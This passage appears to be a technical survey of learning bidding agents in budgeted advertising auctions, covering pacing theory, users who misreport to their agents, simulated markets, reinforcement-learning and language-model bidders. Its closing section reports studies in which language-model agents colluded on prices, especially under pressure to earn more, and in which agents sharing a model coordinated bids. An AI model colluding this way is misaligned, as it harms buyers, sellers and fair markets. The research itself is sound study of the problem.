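Here G is the potential. The bound extends from τ − 1 remaining rounds to τ if one round's earnings plus the change in G/η never exceed R* plus the error. Since α changes by η(ρ_L − z), the change in G/η is about G′(α)(ρ_L − z). The slope of G is never positive, so this term works as a deduction from the optimizer's earnings for each unit the learner underspends. The deduction reflects a real cost to the optimizer, because a learner that underspends bids more later.

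For each α, the proof uses the smallest charge that keeps the round's total at or below R*. This charge is finite and never increases with α. The condition on values ensures that the charge eventually reaches zero, because at high multipliers the learner bids too much for any item it values at all. G is therefore bounded, and the optimizer gains at most order 1/η over the whole campaign by steering the learner. Because the charge can jump as α changes, the proof averages it over a short interval, which creates the error of order √η per round.

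Without the condition on values, the optimizer can exceed its equilibrium value by almost a constant amount per round. In the counterexample, the optimizer values every item at 1. The learner values half of the items at 1 and the rest between 0 and 1/2, mostly close to 0. In equilibrium, the optimizer competes for half of the campaign and then stops. It can do better by stopping slightly earlier and then making a small constant bid. The learner raises its multiplier only gradually, and it would need an enormous multiplier to outbid the optimizer for the items it values least.

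A parameter δ controls how tightly the learner's low values cluster near zero, and a smaller δ means tighter clustering. With a step size of T^(−2/3), the optimizer's extra gain over T rounds is of order T^(1−δ/3). For δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the optimizer's total is nearly twice its equilibrium value, based on the leading terms. This market is artificial, though, since half of the learner's low values would be below 10^(−30). Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos also found considerable gains in simulations with up to ten million rounds.

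### Other games with budgets

The simple controller has no counterpart in general games, because a learner that doesn't randomise can be easy to exploit. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. An optimizer that can predict the learner's coin wins every round, although its Stackelberg value is only 1/2. Low regret on every interval of time doesn't prevent exploitation either. Online gradient ascent has this property, but in one three-by-three game without budgets, an optimizer earns 1/2 per round against it, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

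*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) gives a randomised algorithm that works for every two-player game with budgets. In each round, the learner forecasts the payoff and cost of each of its actions and plays its best response to the forecast. The forecasts are calibrated, meaning their errors cancel out over the rounds in which the learner gave the same response. An optimizer that switches strategies therefore can't rely on the learner to keep making the same mistake.

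This algorithm limits the optimizer to its equilibrium value plus order √T. It also gives the learner regret of order √T on each interval in which the optimizer keeps to one strategy, provided there are only a few such intervals. After each round, the learner must see what every action would have earned and cost. The method is impractical for auctions because each rule mapping values to bids would be a separate action, and there are exponentially many such rules even after rounding.

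### Pacing in large markets

Balseiro and Gur show that when all bidders in a large market are utility maximisers and use pacing, their strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium. According to the abstract of *Learning in Repeated Auctions with Budgets*, this holds even against an optimizer with complete information about the market.

As Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos summarise it, the result requires that any two agents rarely want the same item. An optimizer then has little influence on any one rival's multiplier. For example, if it sets the price for only 1% of a rival's spending, doubling its bids raises that rival's costs by about 1%, as long as the rival keeps winning those items. In the two-good market, by contrast, A sets the price of everything B buys. A specialised advertising market with two or three main competitors may be closer to the two-good market than to Balseiro and Gur's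 large market, even if thousands of other advertisers use the platform.

### Users who misreport their values

An advertiser can also influence its rivals by giving false information to its own agent. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) model this as a meta-game in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*. Each user reports some parameters, such as a value, to its agent. The agents then play many rounds against one another, each trying to minimise regret according to its user's report. Each user's payoff is its long-run average utility under its true parameters. Kolumbus and Nisan call a meta-game manipulation-free if it is a Nash equilibrium for all users to report truthfully.

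Many meta-games are not. In one example, the first user's agent chooses Top or Bottom, and the second user's agent chooses Left or Right. The table shows the first user's payoffs.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | 4 |

Bottom is always better for the first user. The second user prefers Left against Bottom and Right against Top, by 1 in each case. If both users report truthfully, the agents learn to play Bottom and Left, and the first user gets 2. If the first user instead claims that the outcome Top and Left is worth 5, its agent plays Top half of the time on average, the other agent plays Left only a quarter of the time, and the first user's true average payoff rises to 3. As the claimed value grows, the payoff approaches 3.5, the user's Stackelberg value. The false report in effect commits the agent to a strategy it would not have learned from the true payoffs.

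Kolumbus and Nisan prove that a user with a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, can gain from misreporting whenever its Stackelberg outcome differs from the truthful one and it can choose from a wide enough range of reports. When several users misreport, they may all gain, as both do in the example, or all lose. Two firms can both lose, for instance, in a market where their agents choose how much to produce. Each firm earns 1/36 if both report their costs truthfully. One firm can raise its profit to 1/32 by understating its costs, but if both do so, each earns only 1/50 in equilibrium.

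Kolumbus and Nisan's *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) applies the model to auctions without budgets and finds that learning can reverse the usual advice about truthfulness. Suppose two agents in a repeated second-price auction use multiplicative weights, and their users report values of 1 and 0.5. The first agent learns to win every time. The second then gains nothing from any bid, so it has no reason to keep bidding 0.5, and its bids spread out between 0 and 0.5. The winner pays about 0.27 on average. If the first agent's user has a true value of 0.4, they would lose to the second agent by reporting truthfully, but by reporting 1 they win every round and gain about 0.13 each time.

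In first-price auctions, the losing agent has to keep bidding close to its value, because the winner would otherwise lower its own bid. If the agents' bids converge to a stable distribution, the user with the higher value wins almost always and pays about the second-highest value. The users are effectively in a second-price auction, so they have no reason to misreport their values. The result covers mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose actions that have done badly so far.

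When two ranked ad slots are for sale and each winner pays its own bid, users who misreport their values can cost the auctioneer most of its revenue. In the users' equilibrium, one user exaggerates its value as much as possible and the other understates its value somewhat. The auctioneer then keeps 11% of total welfare, down from 31% with truthful reports.

### Users who choose their budgets strategically

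Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, study a meta-game in which each user gives its agent a budget and a maximum bid per click. They leave out the learning process and assume that the agents reach the first-price pacing equilibrium under these limits. They chose first-price auctions because that equilibrium's prices are unique, so the reported limits determine each user's payoff.

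Stating a low budget is a way to shade bids. Suppose two users want one good, value it at 1 and 0.8, and have no real budget limits. If both report this truthfully, the first user pays 1 and gains nothing. The meta-game has at least two equilibria:

| Stated budgets | Price | First user's share | Total value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.247 and 0.198 | 0.44 | 56% | 0.91 | 0.44 |

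In the second equilibrium, both users understate what they could spend and share the good at a lower price. The first user could buy the whole good by raising its budget to 0.8, but its gain would fall from 0.31 to 0.20.

Other meta-games have no equilibrium in fixed reports. Suppose two users each have a budget of 1/2 and value their favourite good at 1 and the other's favourite at 1/2. With truthful reports, each pays 1/2 for its favourite. Either user can state a budget of 1/4 and still win, because the rival offers only 1/4 for that good. The rival can respond by lowering its own stated budget. But once prices are very low, a user would rather raise its stated budget to buy some of the other good too. If the users care only about value, however, truthful reporting is an equilibrium.

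Despite this strategic behaviour, Feng and colleagues prove that every equilibrium in fixed reports achieves at least half of the optimal liquid welfare. They measure liquid welfare by what users are truly willing to pay, not by the budgets they state. The theorem allows for users whose preferences are more complex than their reports, including those who value each extra click less than the one before. No better guarantee is possible, because in the market of agents C and D, truthful reporting is an equilibrium that loses almost half of the optimum.

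The proof depends on how much a user's own budget affects the price. Suppose two users with no limits on their bids share one good, and the rival states a budget of 1. The good is then divided in proportion to stated budgets. A user needs a budget of 1 to get half of it, 9 to get 90% and 99 to get 99%, and the price rises from 2 to 10 to 100. In general, a user with share x at price p pays p/(1 − x) per unit for a little more of the good, because the price of its existing share rises too. If it has money left in equilibrium, its value v per unit can't exceed this cost. If the best allocation would give it a larger share x*, the value it misses is therefore at most

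v(x* − x) ≤ p(x* − x)/(1 − x) ≤ p x*

Adding this up over users shows that the total missed value is at most the seller's revenue, and the bound of one half follows as it does for pacing equilibria.

If users randomise their reports or don't know each other's preferences, the guarantee falls to a quarter of the optimum. Both guarantees still hold if users can state only a budget. If they can state only a maximum bid, the optimal liquid welfare can exceed the equilibrium's by a factor proportional to the number of users. Unlike a maximum bid alone, a budget protects a user from unexpectedly high spending when the user can't predict rivals' reports.

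## Simulated markets and other kinds of learning agent

Researchers have used simulated markets to study how well agents do in ordinary markets, because the half-optimal theorem guarantees only a minimum level of performance for gradient pacing. They have also used them to study other kinds of agent, since the theorem doesn't cover many of the programs that bid in practice, such as neural networks trained by trial and error.

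### Replaying a week of Bing auctions

Gaitonde and colleagues used a random sample of about 2.4 million auctions from seven days in April 2022 on Microsoft's Bing advertising platform. The data include the campaigns in each auction, their bids and predicted click rates, and their daily budgets.

In the replay, campaigns that appeared in fewer than 1,000 auctions kept their original bids. Every other campaign got a bidding agent, and all the agents learned at the same time. A campaign's value for an impression was proportional to its predicted click rate. Each impression went to a single winner under first-price or second-price rules.

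To simulate longer campaigns, Gaitonde and colleagues ran through the data up to 100 times, using a new random half of the auctions on each pass. They measured each agent's regret against its best fixed multiplier in hindsight and estimated the exponent a for which regret grows like T^a, where T is the number of auctions. For value maximisers using gradient pacing, a was 0.573 in second-price auctions and 0.540 in first-price auctions. With an exponent of 0.573, ten times as many auctions produce 3.7 times as much regret, so regret per auction falls by 63%.

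They also tested three other learning rules, tuning each one separately for each payment rule.

| Learning rule | Regret exponent, second-price | Regret exponent, first-price | Liquid welfare, second-price | Liquid welfare, first-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient pacing | 0.573 | 0.540 | 22.84 | 23.42 |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.574 | 0.538 | 22.84 | 23.41 |
| Adam | 0.565 | 0.547 | 22.65 | 23.15 |
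| Multiplicative updates | 0.679 | 0.692 | 22.60 | 23.14 |

The exponents in the table are for value maximisers. For utility maximisers in second-price auctions, they were 0.581 to 0.584 for the first three rules and 0.684 for multiplicative updates.

The optimistic forecast made no measurable difference. Adam, a popular method for training neural networks, averages past errors and adjusts its own step size. Over the campaigns in the data, it had higher total regret than gradient pacing, even in second-price auctions, where its exponent was slightly lower. Gaitonde and colleagues suggest that Adam takes longer to settle, which hurts campaigns that enter few auctions.

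Multiplicative updates had clearly higher regret. This rule changes μ by a fixed percentage, up if the last payment was above target and down if it was below. Borgs and colleagues designed such a rule for daily adjustments. When the rule is applied after every auction, μ stops drifting only if payments exceed the target about half the time. A campaign that can afford to win one auction in ten would therefore keep raising its bids until it won far more often, which may explain the high regret.

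Liquid welfare differs by at most 1.2% between the rules. These differences are much smaller than the reported standard errors of about 2.2, although Gaitonde and colleagues found the lead of the two gradient rules statistically significant over 1,000 runs. The welfare figures are in normalised units, so they show how the rules rank but not how close any of them came to the optimum.

### What replayed data cannot show

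Auction logs record the results of the bids that agents made. As Patard, Pla and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynamAuction*, evaluating a different strategy requires assumptions about what would have happened. The Bing records include every participant's bid, so a simulation can work out new winners and prices. But the replay holds other parts of the market fixed, so advertisers don't change their budgets or leave the platform when results are poor. It also uses predicted click rates in place of values that nobody observed.

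Repeating one week of data also makes the market unusually stable. Real campaigns that run for 100 weeks face holidays, new competitors and changing demand. Each pass of the replay draws from the same auctions, which brings the environment closer to the stochastic one in which learning is easiest. The estimated exponents also combine campaigns of very different sizes, so they partly reflect differences between large and small campaigns and may not describe how any one campaign's regret grows.

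Yang and colleagues suggest that a platform could monitor live agents for large, lasting swings in their shadow prices. Such swings are a warning of high regret, because the paper's lower bound on an agent's regret rises with the variance of its shadow price. In the paper's three-agent simulations, cycles appeared under both mirror descent and controllers.

### Experiments that vary the market

A replay covers one market, whereas Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, simulated many and varied six of their features in every combination. Each feature had two settings, which gave 64 combinations, and Rawat ran each one eight times. Each run had 100 campaigns of 1,000 auctions. Budgets were refilled between campaigns, but the agents kept what they had learned.

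In the first budgeted experiment (3a), agents updated μ by multiplicative weights. The experiment varied the payment rule, the number of bidders (two or four), the budget, the reserve price, the spread of values, and whether agents maximised value or utility. Experiment 3b used a proportional-integral controller and varied how strongly the controller reacted in place of the agents' goal.

The table gives average revenue per campaign, calculated from Rawat's estimated effects.

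| Change | Multiplicative weights (3a) | Controller (3b) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per auction from 25% to 100% of an item's average value | 2,250 → 6,263 | 2,335 → 4,967 |
| From two bidders to four | 3,098 → 5,415 | 2,983 → 4,319 |
| From second-price to first-price | 4,073 → 4,441 | 3,193 → 4,109 |
| From value maximisers to utility maximisers | 5,685 → 2,829 | Not varied |

Budgets mattered most in both experiments. The number of bidders also had a large effect, partly because each new bidder brought its own budget. The strength of the controller's reactions hardly mattered, although the two settings differed by a factor of ten. Both settings may have been too strong. As Rawat writes the update, the controller reacts in every auction to the whole spending gap built up so far. At the stronger setting, an agent 2 units behind its plan, about the value of one item, would raise its multiplier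 by at least 1.8, more than the full range of 0.01 to 1.5.

### How efficient the budgeted markets were

Rawat measured the price of anarchy as the best liquid welfare achievable with hindsight divided by the liquid welfare the agents achieved. It stayed well below 2 in every setting of both experiments, and changing any one feature moved it by about 0.04 or less. The payment rule had no significant effect on it in experiment 3a. In experiment 3b, first-price auctions raised it by about 0.03, which means they were slightly less efficient, though they brought in more revenue.

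The theorem guaranteeing at least half the optimal welfare does not apply to either experiment, because the agents use other update rules and some bid above their values. With four value maximisers, bids averaged more than 1.5 times value in some settings. The results are therefore evidence that welfare can be good even when the theorem's assumptions do not hold.

But these markets were unlikely to lose much liquid welfare. The market of agents C and D loses almost half of it. There, C has a high value and a small budget, while D has a low value and plenty of money. Rawat gave every agent in a market a budget in the same proportion to its average value. Even with the smaller budgets, four agents together had enough money to pay roughly the average value of every item.

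### Why first-price auctions earned more

Rawat also tested learners without budgets. Some used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each bid's long-term payoff and usually picks the bid with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries a different one. Others used contextual bandits, which predict each bid's immediate payoff from information such as the agent's value. LinUCB and Thompson sampling are bandit methods that differ in how they explore uncertain options.

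| Agents | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, constant values | +0.8% |
| Q-learning, varying values | −11.0% |
| LinUCB | −19.0% |
| Thompson sampling | −8.7% |
| Budgeted, multiplicative weights | +9.0% |
| Budgeted, controller | +28.7% |

In most of the unbudgeted markets, agents in first-price auctions lowered their bids so much that the seller earned less than in second-price auctions. When agents had budgets, the seller earned more in first-price auctions. Rawat concludes that a platform should know how its bidders learn before it chooses a payment rule.

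Rawat doesn't try to explain the reversal, but the estimated effects suggest a simple cause. In experiment 3a, the whole advantage of first-price auctions came from utility maximisers, whose payments rose from 2,462 to 3,195 per campaign. Value maximisers paid almost exactly the same under both rules. In experiment 3b, first-price auctions earned 41% more when budgets were large but only 6% more when they were small.

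The agents in these experiments use the same bidding formula under both payment rules, so a utility maximiser with plenty of money bids close to its full value. In a second-price auction it pays a rival's lower bid, but in a first-price auction it pays its own bid and gains almost nothing. A Q-learner or bandit can learn that bidding lower is more profitable. The extra revenue may come from agents that fail to shade their bids, and it could disappear if platforms used agents that learn to do so.

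### Agents that learn a whole bidding policy

A pacing agent learns one number, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can learn a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation it might face. *Adaptive Risk-Aware Bidding with Budget Constraint in Display Advertising* (2022) describes the situation, or state, by the number of rounds left, the budget left and the features of the current impression. If the agent wins, it pays the price from its budget and receives a reward equal to the predicted click rate; if it loses, its budget stays the same.

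Let V(t, b) be the value an agent can expect to win with t rounds and an amount b left. With t rounds left, it should buy an item of value v at price p if

v + V(t − 1, b − p) ≥ V(t − 1, b)

The item must be worth at least as much as the agent could expect to get later with the same money. When p is small compared with b, that later value is about p times the slope of V with respect to money. The best bid is then v divided by this slope, which is the pacing rule for a value maximiser with the slope as the shadow price.

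The difference shows when little time or money remains. Suppose items are worth 1.0 or 0.6 with equal probability, the price is always 0.5, and the agent has exactly 0.5 left. In the last round it should buy either item, so keeping its money until then is worth 0.8 on average. One round earlier, it should refuse an item worth 0.6 and keep the money. A policy can include this change in behaviour between rounds, whereas a pacing agent's multiplier depends only on its past spending errors.

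A complete policy is much harder to learn. A campaign with 1,000 rounds and a budget of 1,000 cents has about a million combinations of time and money, before the agent considers any features of the impression. Developers therefore train neural networks to estimate V or to choose bids directly. Patard and colleagues note that some recent systems model whole sequences of bids, because the current state may leave out useful information about the past.

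Past wins can also change what later items are worth. Someone who has just seen an advertisement three times may be less likely to respond the fourth time. Patard and colleagues built a simulator for such effects, in which a method that plans ahead with a model of the market beat three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms. Their agents have no budget, so the result doesn't show which approach paces spending better.

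### Training many agents together

A policy trained against fixed prices becomes outdated when rivals retrain too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Zhao and colleagues dealt with this in search advertising at Alibaba. Each advertiser's agent chose one of 100 bidding levels every hour. Agents trained only for their own advertisers drove up costs for everyone, so Zhao and colleagues rewarded each agent for the value its own advertiser won plus the total value won by all advertisers.

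If the two parts count equally, an agent gains by taking an impression only if no rival values it at more than twice what the agent does. This can improve the allocation, but it also weakens the competition that benefits the seller. The platform in effect coordinates the bids of competing advertisers, so the models' usual assumption that agents are independent no longer holds.

Mou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints*, have the platform compute all the multipliers together. They look for the equilibrium with the highest total value when the agents are value maximisers with budgets. In an example with three agents and ten impressions, every agent spends its whole budget in two different equilibria, but total value is 5.2% higher in one (38.4) than in the other (36.5).

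Their convergence proof assumes what is essentially own-spend dominance. If this condition holds for all multipliers, the market has only one equilibrium, so the platform has no choice to make. The proof therefore doesn't cover markets where the choice of equilibrium matters. Even where it applies, it guarantees only convergence to a point that satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum, which need not be the best equilibrium.

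For live use, Mou and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the multipliers from the impressions seen so far. They tested it in a simulated market with 1,000 agents and 70,000 impressions. A penalty setting controls how strictly the method enforces the equilibrium conditions. The last column shows the most any agent could gain by changing its own multiplier, as a share of the whole market's value.

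| Method | Total value | Revenue | Largest gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents optimised separately | 4,723 | 5,130 | 16.6% |
| Best earlier multi-agent method by total value | 4,880 | 4,855 | 15.7% |
| Mou and colleagues, penalty 10 | 5,572 | 4,670 | 14.0% |
| Mou and colleagues, penalty 50 | 4,980 | 5,291 | 9.8% |
| Mou and colleagues, penalty 100 | 4,693 | 5,479 | 5.2% |

Total value falls as the method enforces equilibrium more strictly, and at the strictest setting it is lower than when agents are optimised separately. The improvement at weaker settings therefore comes partly from multipliers that some agents would benefit from changing. Even a gain of 5.2% is large in a market with 1,000 agents, since it is about 50 times what the average agent wins. With penalties of 50 and 100, the outcomes are closer to equilibrium than those of the other methods, but still not very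 close.

### Language models that bid

Large language models can follow an advertiser's written instructions, which a pacing rule can't, but they are less reliable with long series of numbers. *LBM* (2026) tried several ways of giving a model its campaign's history as text and having it write the next bidding action. The resulting agents didn't spend their full budgets. The system that worked better used one language model to reason about strategy and a separate component to produce the action. Its performance was about the same whether the language model had 3, 7 or 32 billion parameters.

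*On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding* (2026) similarly found that a language model's internal representations contained useful information for bidding under a budget but could not replace the numerical data. Combining the two helped only when the designers did it carefully.

In these systems, language models support a specialised bidding program. *Cattle Trade* (2026) tests language models that make the decisions themselves, in a card game where agents bid for animals with a limited supply of coins. The best agents paid 600 to 750 coins for each complete set of four cards, while one language model paid 1,193. Three simple hand-written programs never overbid. The game also involves bluffing and bargaining, so the results don't measure budgeting skill alone.

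*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) tested a single bidding decision with no spending limit. It gave six open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, a value and five or seven possible bids, each with its chance of winning. The winner pays its own bid, so the best choice maximises the chance of winning times the profit, which is the value minus the bid. With a value of 100, for example, a bid of 60 that wins half the time earns 20 on average, while a bid of 80 that wins 80% of the time earns 16.

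When the models made mistakes, they tended to choose the highest bid on the list, sometimes after correctly calculating that another was better. With reasoning fixed at 768 tokens (a few hundred words), these mistakes cost them 7–17% of the profit that a simple calculator would have earned on eBay data. Five of the models could also reason for up to 4,096 tokens, and with that limit they recovered 91–100% of the calculator's advantage over the same model without reasoning. The models are small, so stronger ones may not share this weakness. An agent with a budget that habitually bid too high would lose more than the overpayment, because it would have less money for later rounds.

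### Which theorems cover these agents

Most positive theoretical results depend on a particular learning rule. The convergence theorems assume that agents adjust their multipliers according to spending errors or switch to best responses. The bound on what an optimizer can gain from a learner with varying values applies to a proportional controller. The first-price welfare theorem of Fikioris and Tardos applies to any algorithm with a known competitive ratio, but training a neural network doesn't establish such a ratio.

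The half-optimal theorem extends somewhat further. Gaitonde and colleagues show that nearly the same guarantee holds for any way of updating the multiplier that meets two conditions for some small number c. Based on past auctions alone, it must be possible to label each round as "unpaced" or "paced" so that

- in every unpaced round, the agent bids at least a fraction 1 − c of its value;
- the total value the agent wins is at least its value minus payments in the unpaced rounds, plus (1 − c)ρ for each paced round.

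An agent fails this test if it bids low for long periods, wins little and leaves much of its budget unspent. The language models in *LBM* that wrote out their own actions may have failed this way. A platform could use an agent's records to check whether it met the conditions in the past, but that wouldn't prove that it always will.

Yang and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies much more widely, for instance to a neural network that sets one multiplier per hour. Such a network can do well in ordinary markets, but better training can't guarantee low regret for all agents in every market unless PPAD-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

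### Collusion and its lookalikes

In tacit collusion, bidders keep prices low without any agreement, because each has learned that bidding more would provoke its rivals. Low bids alone don't prove tacit collusion. A paced agent with a multiplier of 0.7 bids 30% below its value to make its budget last. The two advertisers who alternated under the daily rule of Borgs and colleagues bid half the equilibrium price without a strategy of punishing each other. Rawat warns that regulators who mistake budget pacing for collusion could choose remedies that make matters worse.

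A common test is to make one agent bid more and see whether its rivals retaliate. With pacing agents, the result could mislead in either direction, because these agents adjust their bids to meet a spending target. In a second-price auction, if the agent raises the price of items that a rival keeps winning, the rival overspends and lowers its bids. In a first-price auction, the agent takes items from the rival, which then underspends and raises its bids. An observer might mistake this increase for punishment.

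Rawat measured how bids changed over the 100 campaigns in experiment 3a and found almost no trend, so the agents didn't gradually learn to bid less. Rawat presents this as evidence against a prediction by Paes Leme and colleagues. But their theorems concern agents with return constraints whose multipliers may cycle, and measuring a long-run trend would not detect such cycles. Rawat also didn't test for retaliation, so the experiments don't show whether budgeted learners can collude.

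The evidence on language models comes from studies of pricing rather than budget pacing. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) simulated a market with language models as buyers and sellers. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could message each other, though this is explicit rather than tacit collusion. Pressure from a superior to earn more also increased collusion, and regulatory oversight reduced it. In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) found that sellers using the same kind of language model pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium, although prices had not settled by the end of the simulation.

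Agents may also coordinate without communicating if they use the same model. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) compared models from 19 developers and found that the bids of two agents running the same model were linked, with a measured effect of 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). The effect was 0.0001 for agents running different models.

Such a link can reduce revenue even if each agent's bids look normal on their own. Suppose two agents in a series of first-price auctions each bid 1.0 half the time and 0.5 the other half. If their bids are independent, at least one agent bids 1.0 in three quarters of the auctions, and average revenue is 0.875. If they always make the same bid, average revenue falls to 0.75. A regulator who examined each agent separately would see no difference. In a second-price auction, the same link would raise average revenue from 0.625 to 0.75,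 so its effect depends on the payment rule.
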